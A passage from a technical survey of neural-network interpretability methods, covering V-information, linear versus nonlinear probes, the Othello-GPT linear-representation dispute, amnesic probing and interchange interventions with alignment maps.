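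Optional ignorance now has to apply to each input separately, so that the observer can ignore the representation and still use the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an MLP that fails this condition because its first layer keeps its random initial weights. This layer mixes the inputs, so the rest of the network can't ignore one and keep the other. If the first layer is trainable, training can set the weights for the unwanted input to zero.

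Under this condition, conditional V-information can't be negative. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues measured negative gains using separate probes on BERT and on word vectors. A conditional probe would have received both, and only imperfect training or sampling error could have made it do worse than the probe on word vectors alone.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers above its word embeddings. They used linear probes with a softmax on English text and took the word embeddings as the baseline. The properties they probed for included parts of speech, grammatical relations, named entities (such as people and companies) and the sentiment of a sentence.

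The ELMo results partly confirm Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that probes do better on the first layer than on the second because the word is easier to identify there. For parts of speech, subtracting the scores gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the gap therefore came from information that the word embeddings also supply. For grammatical relations, the gap shrank less, from 0.18 bits (0.99 against 0.81) to 0.13 (1.00 against 0.87).

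In RoBERTa, the two methods differ most for parts of speech. The figures below are in bits. "Best layer" is the layer where a probe without the baseline had the lowest loss, which was layer 7 for sentiment and layer 4 for the rest, with ties for named entities:

| Property | Subtracted, best layer | Subtracted, last layer | Conditional, best layer | Conditional, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
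| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entity | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

Conditional probing shows almost no loss of information about parts of speech between RoBERTa's layer 4 and its last layer, whereas subtraction suggests a loss of a fifth. The later layers mostly lose information that the word embeddings already supply, while the information that depends on the sentence remains usable through the last layer. For sentiment, both methods show a steep decline, so the loss of information already in the word embeddings can't explain it.

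*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) applies the same idea to forecasting. It measures how much information a written text adds to a series of past values by how much *R*² increases when a linear regression uses both instead of the past values alone.

### Usable by whom?

V-information measures, in bits, how much a network's activations help a chosen set of predictors, *V*, predict the answer. Whether a high value is evidence that the probe read the answer rather than computed it depends on *V*, and the theory gives no rule for choosing *V*. High V-information is good evidence that the network has stored the answer if *V* can only copy one activation, but hardly any evidence if *V* contains predictors that could work the answer out from the raw text.

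Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of *V* as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and they want experimenters to choose it for reasons outside the theory. Many experimenters prefer linear families because linear probes can do so little, but the definition of V-information does not favour them.

Results for one family of observers may not hold for another. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one kind of neural network. This worked well against that kind, but other kinds could usually extract more information about the attribute. Finding no V-information therefore shows only that the chosen observer can't use the activations.

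Comparisons between representations also depend on the observer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) measures how well one set of activations can be reconstructed from another. The paper reports 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, using rotations, rotations with scaling, and arbitrary linear maps with a constant added. For every pair, similarity rose with the flexibility of the map, as it must when each family of maps contains the previous one. In the XOR example, linear maps can reconstruct only two thirds of the variance in network B's activations from A's, because they cannot recover any of the third bit. A small ReLU network can reconstruct all of the variance.

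Almudévar and Ortega describe having to choose a family as a crucial design freedom. That is reasonable for an engineer who knows which decoder will use the activations, but less helpful to someone who wants to know what a network has computed, because two experimenters who choose different families can reach opposite conclusions about the same layer.

The observer in the theory is separate from the network itself, because V-information measures what the best predictor in the family *V* could do with the input, not what the network does with it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems, one that always answers correctly about a yes-or-no outcome and one that is wrong half the time. Both have 1 bit of V-information about the outcome, because the best predictor in *V* could always get it right.

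Frey and Ethayarajh compare machines with people as observers. They analysed more than six million product listings from the online marketplace Etsy. An AI model decided whether to select each product. They then fine-tuned a version of the language model Llama to predict that decision from the listing. After the release of ChatGPT, the usable information in the listings rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, the usable information hardly changed.

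### Limits on form, size, data and running time

Different limits on a family of predictors exclude different kinds of computation. A limit on form fixes the type of function. For example, a linear predictor can't compute the XOR of two bits, but it can add up a million weighted inputs. A limit on size caps the number of units or parameters. A network with one hidden layer can compute the XOR of *n* bits with *n* ReLU units, so a family that allows ten units can compute the XOR of ten bits.

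V-information doesn't limit how much data the observer can learn from. In the earlier parity task, the label is the XOR of a hidden subset of 100 random bits, and an observer needs roughly 100 examples to find the subset. If *V* contains the rule for every possible subset, the raw bits have 1 bit of V-information about the label, however many examples the experimenter has. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under certain conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches V-information as the number of examples grows without limit. One condition is that the observer's possible predictors are those in *V*, which don't need to include the true probabilities.

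If all the texts use the same key, the encryption example works only when *V* leaves out programs that have the private key written into them. A limit on running time seems to fit the example best, but it doesn't exclude these programs. If *V* contains every program that answers within a certain number of steps, one of them can use the key to quickly decrypt a text and predict the topic. Since V-entropy is the lowest loss in the family, the encrypted text would then have about as much V-information as the plain text.

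Finzi and colleagues make the general objection that V-entropy can limit the time it takes to make a prediction, but not the time it takes to find the predictor. The best predictor may therefore be very different from any that training would produce.

They start instead from the time-limited description length and split it into two parts. For labels *Y* and activations *X* over a whole dataset, these are:

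epiplexity: S_T(*Y* | *X*) = length of *P**

time-bounded entropy: H_T(*Y* | *X*) = E[−log₂ *P**(*Y* | *X*)]

*P** is the program that gives the shortest total description within the time limit *T*. Epiplexity measures how much structure this observer has to know to predict the labels, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to the observer.

In the parity task, a program that uses the hidden subset needs about 100 bits to specify it, while one that copies a stored answer needs only about 7 bits to specify its position among 101 bits. Both programs predict every label, so V-information is the same in both cases if *V* contains both programs, but their epiplexity differs.

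The limits now also apply to the search for a predictor, because a program must either carry out its own training within the time limit or store the results and become longer. Storing the results may add little length, since a 2,048-bit private key adds only about 2,048 bits to a program that saves a million bits on the labels. The formal definition therefore doesn't exclude the program with the built-in key. Finzi and colleagues are stricter in their practical estimates, where they train neural networks and count the training towards the time limit.

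Finzi and colleagues' simplest estimate of epiplexity adds up how much the loss on each new example exceeds the final loss. Voita and Titov used the same calculation to find how much of an online code describes the probe. Finzi and colleagues call their estimate a heuristic because it doesn't guarantee that a program of this length would run within the time limit. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data that another generates, takes two to ten times as long. *Compositional Objectives* notes that neither method gives a low-compute signal for training a network directly.

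Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity for choosing training data, but their experiments also show how much an observer's limits matter. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule, using three rules that are equally short to write down. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. They made no progress on rule 30, so its output had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, and epiplexity was high.

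For rule 54, Finzi and colleagues also varied the amount of computation. With little computation, the best models predicted the final row directly and had to learn its emerging patterns, as a limited observer of the Game of Life would. Epiplexity rose at first as computation increased. It dropped abruptly once there was enough computation for a model to work through the intermediate steps, probably because the model had learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly.

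## Is a linear probe only reading?

A linear probe can find an answer that the network never worked out, so its success doesn't show that the network had stored the answer. It can also miss answers that the network has stored. Many experimenters still choose linear probes, usually because a nonlinear probe might solve the task by itself. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), which probes models for directions and angles, gives this reason. The reasoning assumes that a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already stored the answer.

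### Why weighted sums?

The main argument for linear probes is that they compute a weighted sum of the activations, which is also the first thing each unit in the next layer does. A single unit in that layer could therefore pick up a property that a linear probe recovers. If recovering the property takes several ReLU units, the next layer would have to do that computation before anything else could use the result.

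Neuroscientists use a similar standard when they decode what a person sees from brain scans. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls the inference behind this work the decoder's dictum: if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The dictum rests on the idea that a simple decoder resembles what the brain does with its own signals.

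Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what information their decoder uses. For example, linear decoders recover the orientation of lines from scans of the primary visual cortex, although the scans are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that respond to orientation. Researchers still disagree about how the decoders do this. Decoders also recover motion better from this area than from area MT+, even though most cells in MT+ respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half in the primary visual cortex do. Researchers can measure every activation in an artificial network exactly, but a linear probe may still use information that the network doesn't.

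### The linear representation hypothesis

Using linear probes also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which states that networks represent features, such as the truth of a sentence, as directions in the space of activations. If they do, a weighted sum of the activations can measure how far they lie along a feature's direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which networks store some features this way, from a strong version, in which they store all of them this way. We can conclude from a linear probe's failure that a feature is absent only if the strong version is true.

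*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. One formal definition, restated in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), requires that moving the activations along a feature's direction leave the probabilities of other attributes unchanged. Measuring a probe's accuracy doesn't test this condition, which is called causal selectivity.

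Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, explain linear features by how transformers pass information along. The output layer is linear, and so is the part of an attention head that copies information between tokens. They prove that any feature read through such a linear map must lie in the same subspace in every context. The proof assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, so it doesn't cover features that only the nonlinear MLP inside a transformer layer can use.

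Their experiment shows how much the network's own decoder matters. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The MLP was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs.

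### Black and white, mine and theirs

The best-known dispute about linear probes concerns the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own turns that row to their colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the moves without showing the board, yet the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

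Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes on Othello-GPT to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that detected only which squares were occupied and guessed their colour at random would be wrong on about 23.5%. The linear probes had therefore learned very little about colour. An MLP probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares, compared with at least 25.4% on an untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

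Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the probe might be computing the board from simpler features. While examining individual units, Nanda noticed that some fired on every other move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both, so it makes sense for the model to track whose disc is on a square instead of its colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares from the point of view of the current player:

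| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The two sets of labels differ by an XOR. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player, and let *w* be 1 if that player is white. The disc is black exactly when *m* XOR *w* is 1. Nanda guesses that the MLP probe extracted these two features and computed their XOR. Nanda also found that a linear probe trained only on every other move predicts black and white almost perfectly. This fits the guess, because the current player is then always the same colour and *w* is constant. On the remaining moves, the same probe works reasonably well if its answers are reversed.

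Othello-GPT therefore resembles network A, which stores the inputs to an XOR, when the label is "black", and network B, which stores the XOR's output, when the label is "mine". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that a linear probe can recover the board state under the new labels, even in a single-layer model.

According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted beforehand that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had thought the representation itself was nonlinear. The first study had changed the model's moves by adjusting its activations until the MLP probe's output matched a different board. After this change, the model's predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors for the new board, compared with 2.72 without it. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction worked equally well, with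 0.10 errors, so the first method's success was not evidence that the encoding was nonlinear.

Whether an encoding is linear can depend on which quantity we call the feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a unit that stores the squared distance between two objects. The unit represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which Newton's law of gravity uses.

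The same doubt applies when researchers infer a nonlinear encoding from the gap between two probes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) subtracts a linear readout's accuracy from an MLP's and takes a large difference as a sign of nonlinear encoding. On Othello-GPT, the MLP probe beat the linear probe by more than 20 points because it did an extra step. Li and Subramani found linear probes more selective than MLP probes and attribute some of the MLPs' extra signal to memorization.

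### Onions and circles

In some networks, though, changing the labels doesn't help. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single vector of activations. They found that the smallest networks store each token along its own direction, which is the same wherever the token occurs, and mark its position by the length of its vector. They call this an onion representation.

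A toy version of theirs shows how it works. The first token has size 1, and each later token has 0.4 times the size of the one before. The sequence A, B, B becomes

A + 0.4B + 0.16B = A + 0.56B

The network outputs the largest component, A, and subtracts it. That leaves 0.56B, so it outputs B and subtracts 0.4B, which leaves 0.16B for the last token.

Suppose a linear probe has to tell whether the second token is B. If A and B are the only tokens, their amounts always add up to 1.56, so the probe has only one independent number. The amount of B is 0.4 for A, B, A (where the right answer is yes), 1 for B, A, A (no), and 1.4 for B, B, A (yes). No single threshold can give all three answers.

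Networks with 64 units repeated 97% of sequences correctly. A linear probe on their activations reached 1% accuracy and an MLP probe 4%, but a decoder that fed each output back in, as the network does, reached 98%. The larger networks stored each position in its own subspace, and with 1,024 units the linear probe reached 99%. The form of the representation also depended on how the network had to produce its output. When networks with 64 units had to repeat the sequence without receiving their own outputs, they did not learn onion representations, and linear probes reached 89%.

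Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. But they note that onion representations suit only tasks where the network reads tokens in order, and that they found them only in small networks. Large language models may have a similar reason to compress, since they have to fit many features into relatively few activations.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) shows that some features in larger models need more than one direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week form a circle, and so do the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps later. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together.

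If the days of the week are seven evenly spaced points on a circle, a linear probe with one score per day can identify the day without error, because a straight line can separate each point from the other six. But if the experimenter numbers the days from 0 to 6 and fits a linear regression to the same points, the regression explains only about 66% of the variance in those numbers. The result depends on how the experimenter encodes the label, even though the position on the circle fully determines the day in both cases.

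Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for nonlinear encoding is. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call it strong, citing onions and circles. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a variable nonlinearly and uses it in that form. The two positions are closer than they seem, because onions come from small networks trained on one task, and circles lie in flat, two-dimensional subspaces, so Engels and colleagues accept that they are linear in that sense.

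*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) offers a newer candidate. It tested six language models on 12 tasks, comparing an MLP probe with "lenses", which apply a model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers. In one case, the answer was among the MLP's top ten guesses 91.2% of the time and among the lenses' top ten only 8.1% of the time. With randomly reassigned answers, the MLP reached 34.6%. In 5 of the 72 combinations of model and task, only the MLP found the answer. But a trained linear probe, unlike the lenses, might have found it along a direction that the output layer doesn't use. One of the tasks with high selectivity was to give a word's first letter, which an MLP might work out from information about the spelling.

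### One random unit is enough

A linear probe can also succeed when the network has not worked out the answer. Suppose the layer after network A's passes on *a* and *b* unchanged and adds a few ReLU units with random weights. One of them happens to compute relu(2*a* − *b*). A weighted sum of *a*, *b* and this unit gives the XOR exactly:

| *a* | *b* | relu(2*a* − *b*) | *b* − 3*a* + 2 relu(2*a* − *b*) | *a* XOR *b* |
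|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights 2 and −1 can be replaced by any two weights with opposite signs, as long as the unit has no bias. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, a random unit meets this condition half the time, and the chance that at least one of ten does is 1,023 in 1,024. The V-information about the XOR for logistic regression then rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though the layer is untrained.

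The random unit supplies the nonlinear step, but only the probe learns, from its labels, how to combine that unit with *a* and *b* to get XOR. With other weights, the probe could compute any of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of *a* and *b* from the same three inputs. The probe's success with XOR is therefore no evidence that the network computed XOR in particular.

Making every function of the stored variables linear gets harder as the number of variables grows. Ten bits have 1,024 combinations of values, so a layer that passes on the ten bits needs at least 1,013 more units to make every function of them linear. For 30 bits, it needs more than a billion. The danger is therefore greatest for properties that depend on only a few stored variables.

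The problem doesn't always arise even then. Othello-GPT stores whose disc is on each square and has nonlinear units in every layer, yet linear probes could not tell black from white. An experimenter can check for the problem by training linear probes on other combinations of the same variables, much as Jin and Rinard did with their altered robot commands. If the probes learn those equally well, their success on the original property means little.

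### What the next layer can use

Because networks differ in what they can decode, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes matching the probe's abilities to the network's by giving it exactly the same design as the component that receives the activations. For the last layer of a language model, this component is linear, so the probe should be linear too. Earlier layers feed into attention heads, which compare pairs of tokens, so the paper uses a probe with the form of an attention head to recover the grammatical structure of sentences.

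The paper estimates that the structure of an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information on average. The new probe recovered up to 28.0 of these bits from BERT's activations. A more restricted probe, similar to one from earlier work, recovered 23, so it underestimated how much an attention head could extract. But none of BERT's actual attention heads computed weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure. The heads could have used this structure, but it is still unknown whether they do, perhaps with each head relying on part of it.

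To apply the principle, an experimenter has to copy the component's form and size and decide how much of the network to include. Most transformer layers also contain an MLP, and an MLP probe can compute *a* XOR *b* itself, so networks A and B both pass the test. If the experimenter includes all the later layers, the probe may be able to compute anything the network has not yet computed.

A stricter version allows only the weighted sum at the start of the next layer, but this is just a linear probe and has the same weakness with random units. It also misses most of an onion representation, because the network can extract only the largest remaining token at each step. The principle is a good way to choose *V* for measuring what a component could extract, but it doesn't separate what the network has computed from what it could still compute.

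### Which maps to permit

Geiger and colleagues describe the choice of decoder as a question of which maps to allow from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. The more maps we allow, the more things we can say the network represents.

In one of their examples, an algorithm checks whether the first two items are the same, then whether the second two are the same, and finally whether the two answers agree. Another circuit computes the first comparison and the final answer directly from the items, without storing the second comparison. Yet we can recover the second comparison from the two stored values, because it is "same" exactly when they are equal. This is the negation of XOR, which no linear map can compute, so we can say that the circuit represents the second comparison only if we permit nonlinear maps.

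Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost any network counts as carrying out almost any algorithm if there is no limit on the maps. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal sense of carrying out an algorithm, but they say that not every such claim explains much. They want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs, and they expect this to work when the map follows how the system itself handles information. That is a reason to try linear maps first, but they think the right restriction may depend on the kind of system and task.

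## Do interventions show what the network itself has computed?

When we say that a network "has" an answer, we might mean that a decoder can recover the answer from the activations, that the network has computed it, or that later layers use it to produce the output. A probe tests only whether the answer is decodable. A digit copied from a question is decodable and may affect the output, although the network didn't compute it. In the XOR example, network B has computed *a* XOR *b*, but perhaps no later layer uses the result. To test whether later layers use an answer, researchers intervene by changing activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as they expect. Some also make the stronger claim that a successful intervention is evidence of what the network has computed.

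### Decodable information that a network doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a chosen property was useless for the task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. An MLP probe on one of these networks still predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The probe reached 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses.

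Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, both accuracies fell to between 63% and 64%, which is still above chance. In a second experiment with artificial strings, the task was to tell whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Their accuracy was lower on networks with fewer units, which have less room for irrelevant information.

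Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use more directly by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT then predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and continued until no classifier did more than a point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the results for BERT's last layer, with accuracies in percent:

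| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
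| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases fairly accurately, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Removing parts of speech hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions.

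The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions and removing any 738 of them destroys nearly all the information in them. In the other cases, the removed directions might also have held information that correlates with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels alongside the reduced activations and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached 73.8%.

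The finding about phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When the experimenters hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Amnesic probing removes only information that a linear classifier can extract. Network A stores *a* and *b*, but no linear classifier can predict their XOR, so there is nothing to remove, even if the next layer computes the XOR and uses it. Network B has already computed and stored the XOR. The method removes it, but the output stays the same if later layers recompute it from *a* and *b*.

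### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention replaces a value instead of removing it, which allows a more exact prediction. The experimenter first writes down an algorithm that the network might be carrying out, and then does the following:

1. Run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activations that supposedly hold a certain variable.
2. Run it on another input, called the base, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
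3. Run the algorithm on the base input too, with the variable set to its value for the source.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The share of pairs for which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose the algorithm takes three bits, computes *v* = *a* XOR *b*, and outputs *v* XOR *c*:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *v* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
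| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with the source's *v* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts an output of 1 after the swap, although neither input alone gives 1. Suppose network B stores (*a*, *b*, *v*, *c*). Swapping the third activation changes the base's activations from (1, 0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1). If later layers compute *v* XOR *c*, the output is 1, as predicted. If they ignore the stored *v* and recompute it from *a* and *b*, the output stays 0 and the swap fails.

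Network A stores only (*a*, *b*, *c*), so none of its activations holds *v*. Swapping *b* alone gives the right output for this pair, but it works only when the base and the source have the same *a*, which is half the time.

The experimenter can also apply an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. The swap takes place in these coordinates, and the inverse of the map then turns the result back into activations. For network A, let the map be

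(*a*, *b*, *c*) → (*a* XOR *b*, *b*, *c*)

The map turns the base's activations (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 1) and the source's (1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 0, 1). To invert the map, we take the XOR of the first two coordinates, which gives *a* = 0, so the new activations are (0, 0, 1). Network A then computes 0 XOR 0 XOR 1 = 1, as predicted. The swap works for every pair of inputs, so the intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the map, not network A, has computed *v* at this layer.

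Network A can pass the test even without a map. If the experimenter assigns both *a* and *b* to the variable *v* and swaps them together, the later layers compute the source's *v* from the source's bits, and the output is again correct for every pair. A successful swap therefore shows that later layers depend on something in the swapped coordinates that determines *v*, either *v* itself or the values it is computed from.

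### Any algorithm can fit any network

In practice, experimenters train the alignment map instead of writing it by hand. In a method called distributed alignment search, they fix the number of coordinates for each variable, then adjust the map by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. As with a probe, the network is frozen and the map is trained on labels, which here come from the algorithm.

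The theorem of Sutter and colleagues about unrestricted maps applies to this test. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output results from some set of activations.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables can have a unit of its own, in an order that matches the order of computation, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
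5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map that reaches 100% intervention accuracy, as long as the swapped values come from runs on real inputs.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because no two inputs share activations, the map can in effect look up which input the network received, calculate each of the algorithm's variables, and write each one into its own coordinate. It keeps the remaining information in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map looks up activations from which the later layers will produce the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map for network A did the same on a small scale.

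The assumptions are fairly mild. Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second for transformers that read text from left to right. The third can fail in theory, because a language model with a very large vocabulary may be unable to make some words its most probable output, but this seems rare.

The experiments show that training can find such maps. One task applies the comparisons from the earlier example by Geiger and colleagues to four short lists of numbers. The network has to determine whether the two pairs of lists agree, meaning that both match or neither does. Sutter and colleagues trained a small MLP that solved the task more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, algorithms that compute one or both of the matches first were much harder to align with the third layer than with earlier ones, which might suggest that the network no longer stores the matches separately by then. This pattern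 disappeared with a ten-layer nonlinear map, which gave nearly perfect alignment at every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps were still over 80% accurate.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. The model has to continue a sentence like "Ann and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to" with "Ann". The proposed algorithm first determines whether the names occur in the order Ann, Ben, Ann or Ann, Ben, Ben, and then uses that order to choose the name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached an intervention accuracy of 100% on randomly initialized models of all sizes.

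Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's and came close to 100% only once training was complete.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so a network that fails the task still gives its wrong answer. But when the inputs differ, their activations differ too, and a powerful map can turn that difference into whatever change the algorithm requires.

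The linear maps' accuracy closely matches the model's, which suggests that the maps measure something real about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes did better than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

### Do the maps work on new inputs?

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof an extreme form of overfitting. In the task with four lists, for example, no map did much better than 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first list, probably because the maps were too small to learn the necessary function.

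The maps that succeeded also worked on held-out examples. But on the task with names, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that were not in the training sentences. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names, just as probes in a control task learn the random tags of particular words.

Geiger and colleagues give an example of such a test. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by saying that the child checks each pair for sameness and then compares the results. We would then expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too, once the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, our explanation was wrong or too general. Geiger and colleagues also report that Huang and others successfully predicted how language models would do on variants of a task, using variables located with linear maps.

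Testing on new inputs can expose a map that works as a lookup table, but not one that has learned a short rule. The map for network A contains a single XOR and works on every possible input, so new inputs can't expose it. Control tasks have the same limitation. An experimenter can reduce it, as with probes, by training the same kind of map for a different algorithm that the network has no reason to carry out, or on a network with random weights.

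Restricting maps to linear functions doesn't solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). No later layer uses this unit. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model correctly continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

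Let *g* be the gender unit and *n* the position along the verb direction, where a negative *n* gives "is" and a positive one gives "are". Suppose *g* is −1 for the man and 1 for the woman, and *n* is −0.5 for both sentences. A linear map can use *g* + *n* and *g* − *n* as its coordinates, which are −1.5 and −0.5 for the man and 0.5 and 1.5 for the woman. If we replace only the man's *g* + *n* with the woman's, his sentence has *g* + *n* = 0.5 and *g* − *n* = −0.5, so *g* is 0 and *n* is 0.5, and the model continues with "are". The map created this apparent effect of gender on the verb by combining a direction the model doesn't use with one it does.

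Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a connection a parasite feature. They show that distributed alignment search with linear maps finds parasite features in language models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### Has a model worked out a value before writing it?

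Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Asked for *a*, where *a* = 1 + *b* and *b* = 2 + 3, a model may write "*b* = 5" and then "*a* = 6". It might have worked out *b* while reading the question or only when writing it down. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) re-examines a study by Kudo and colleagues (2026), who concluded that models compute such values only as they write. Kudo and colleagues counted a value as computed if their probe identified it at least 90% of the time. Before the written reasoning began, the probe identified *b* 51% of the time and *a* 18% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% during the reasoning.

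Shalev Merin shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent. Merin tested a digit that the model only had to copy from the question, using families of ten prompts that differed in this one digit. Merin recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the family's average. What remains is an effect of the digit, because the prompts are otherwise identical.

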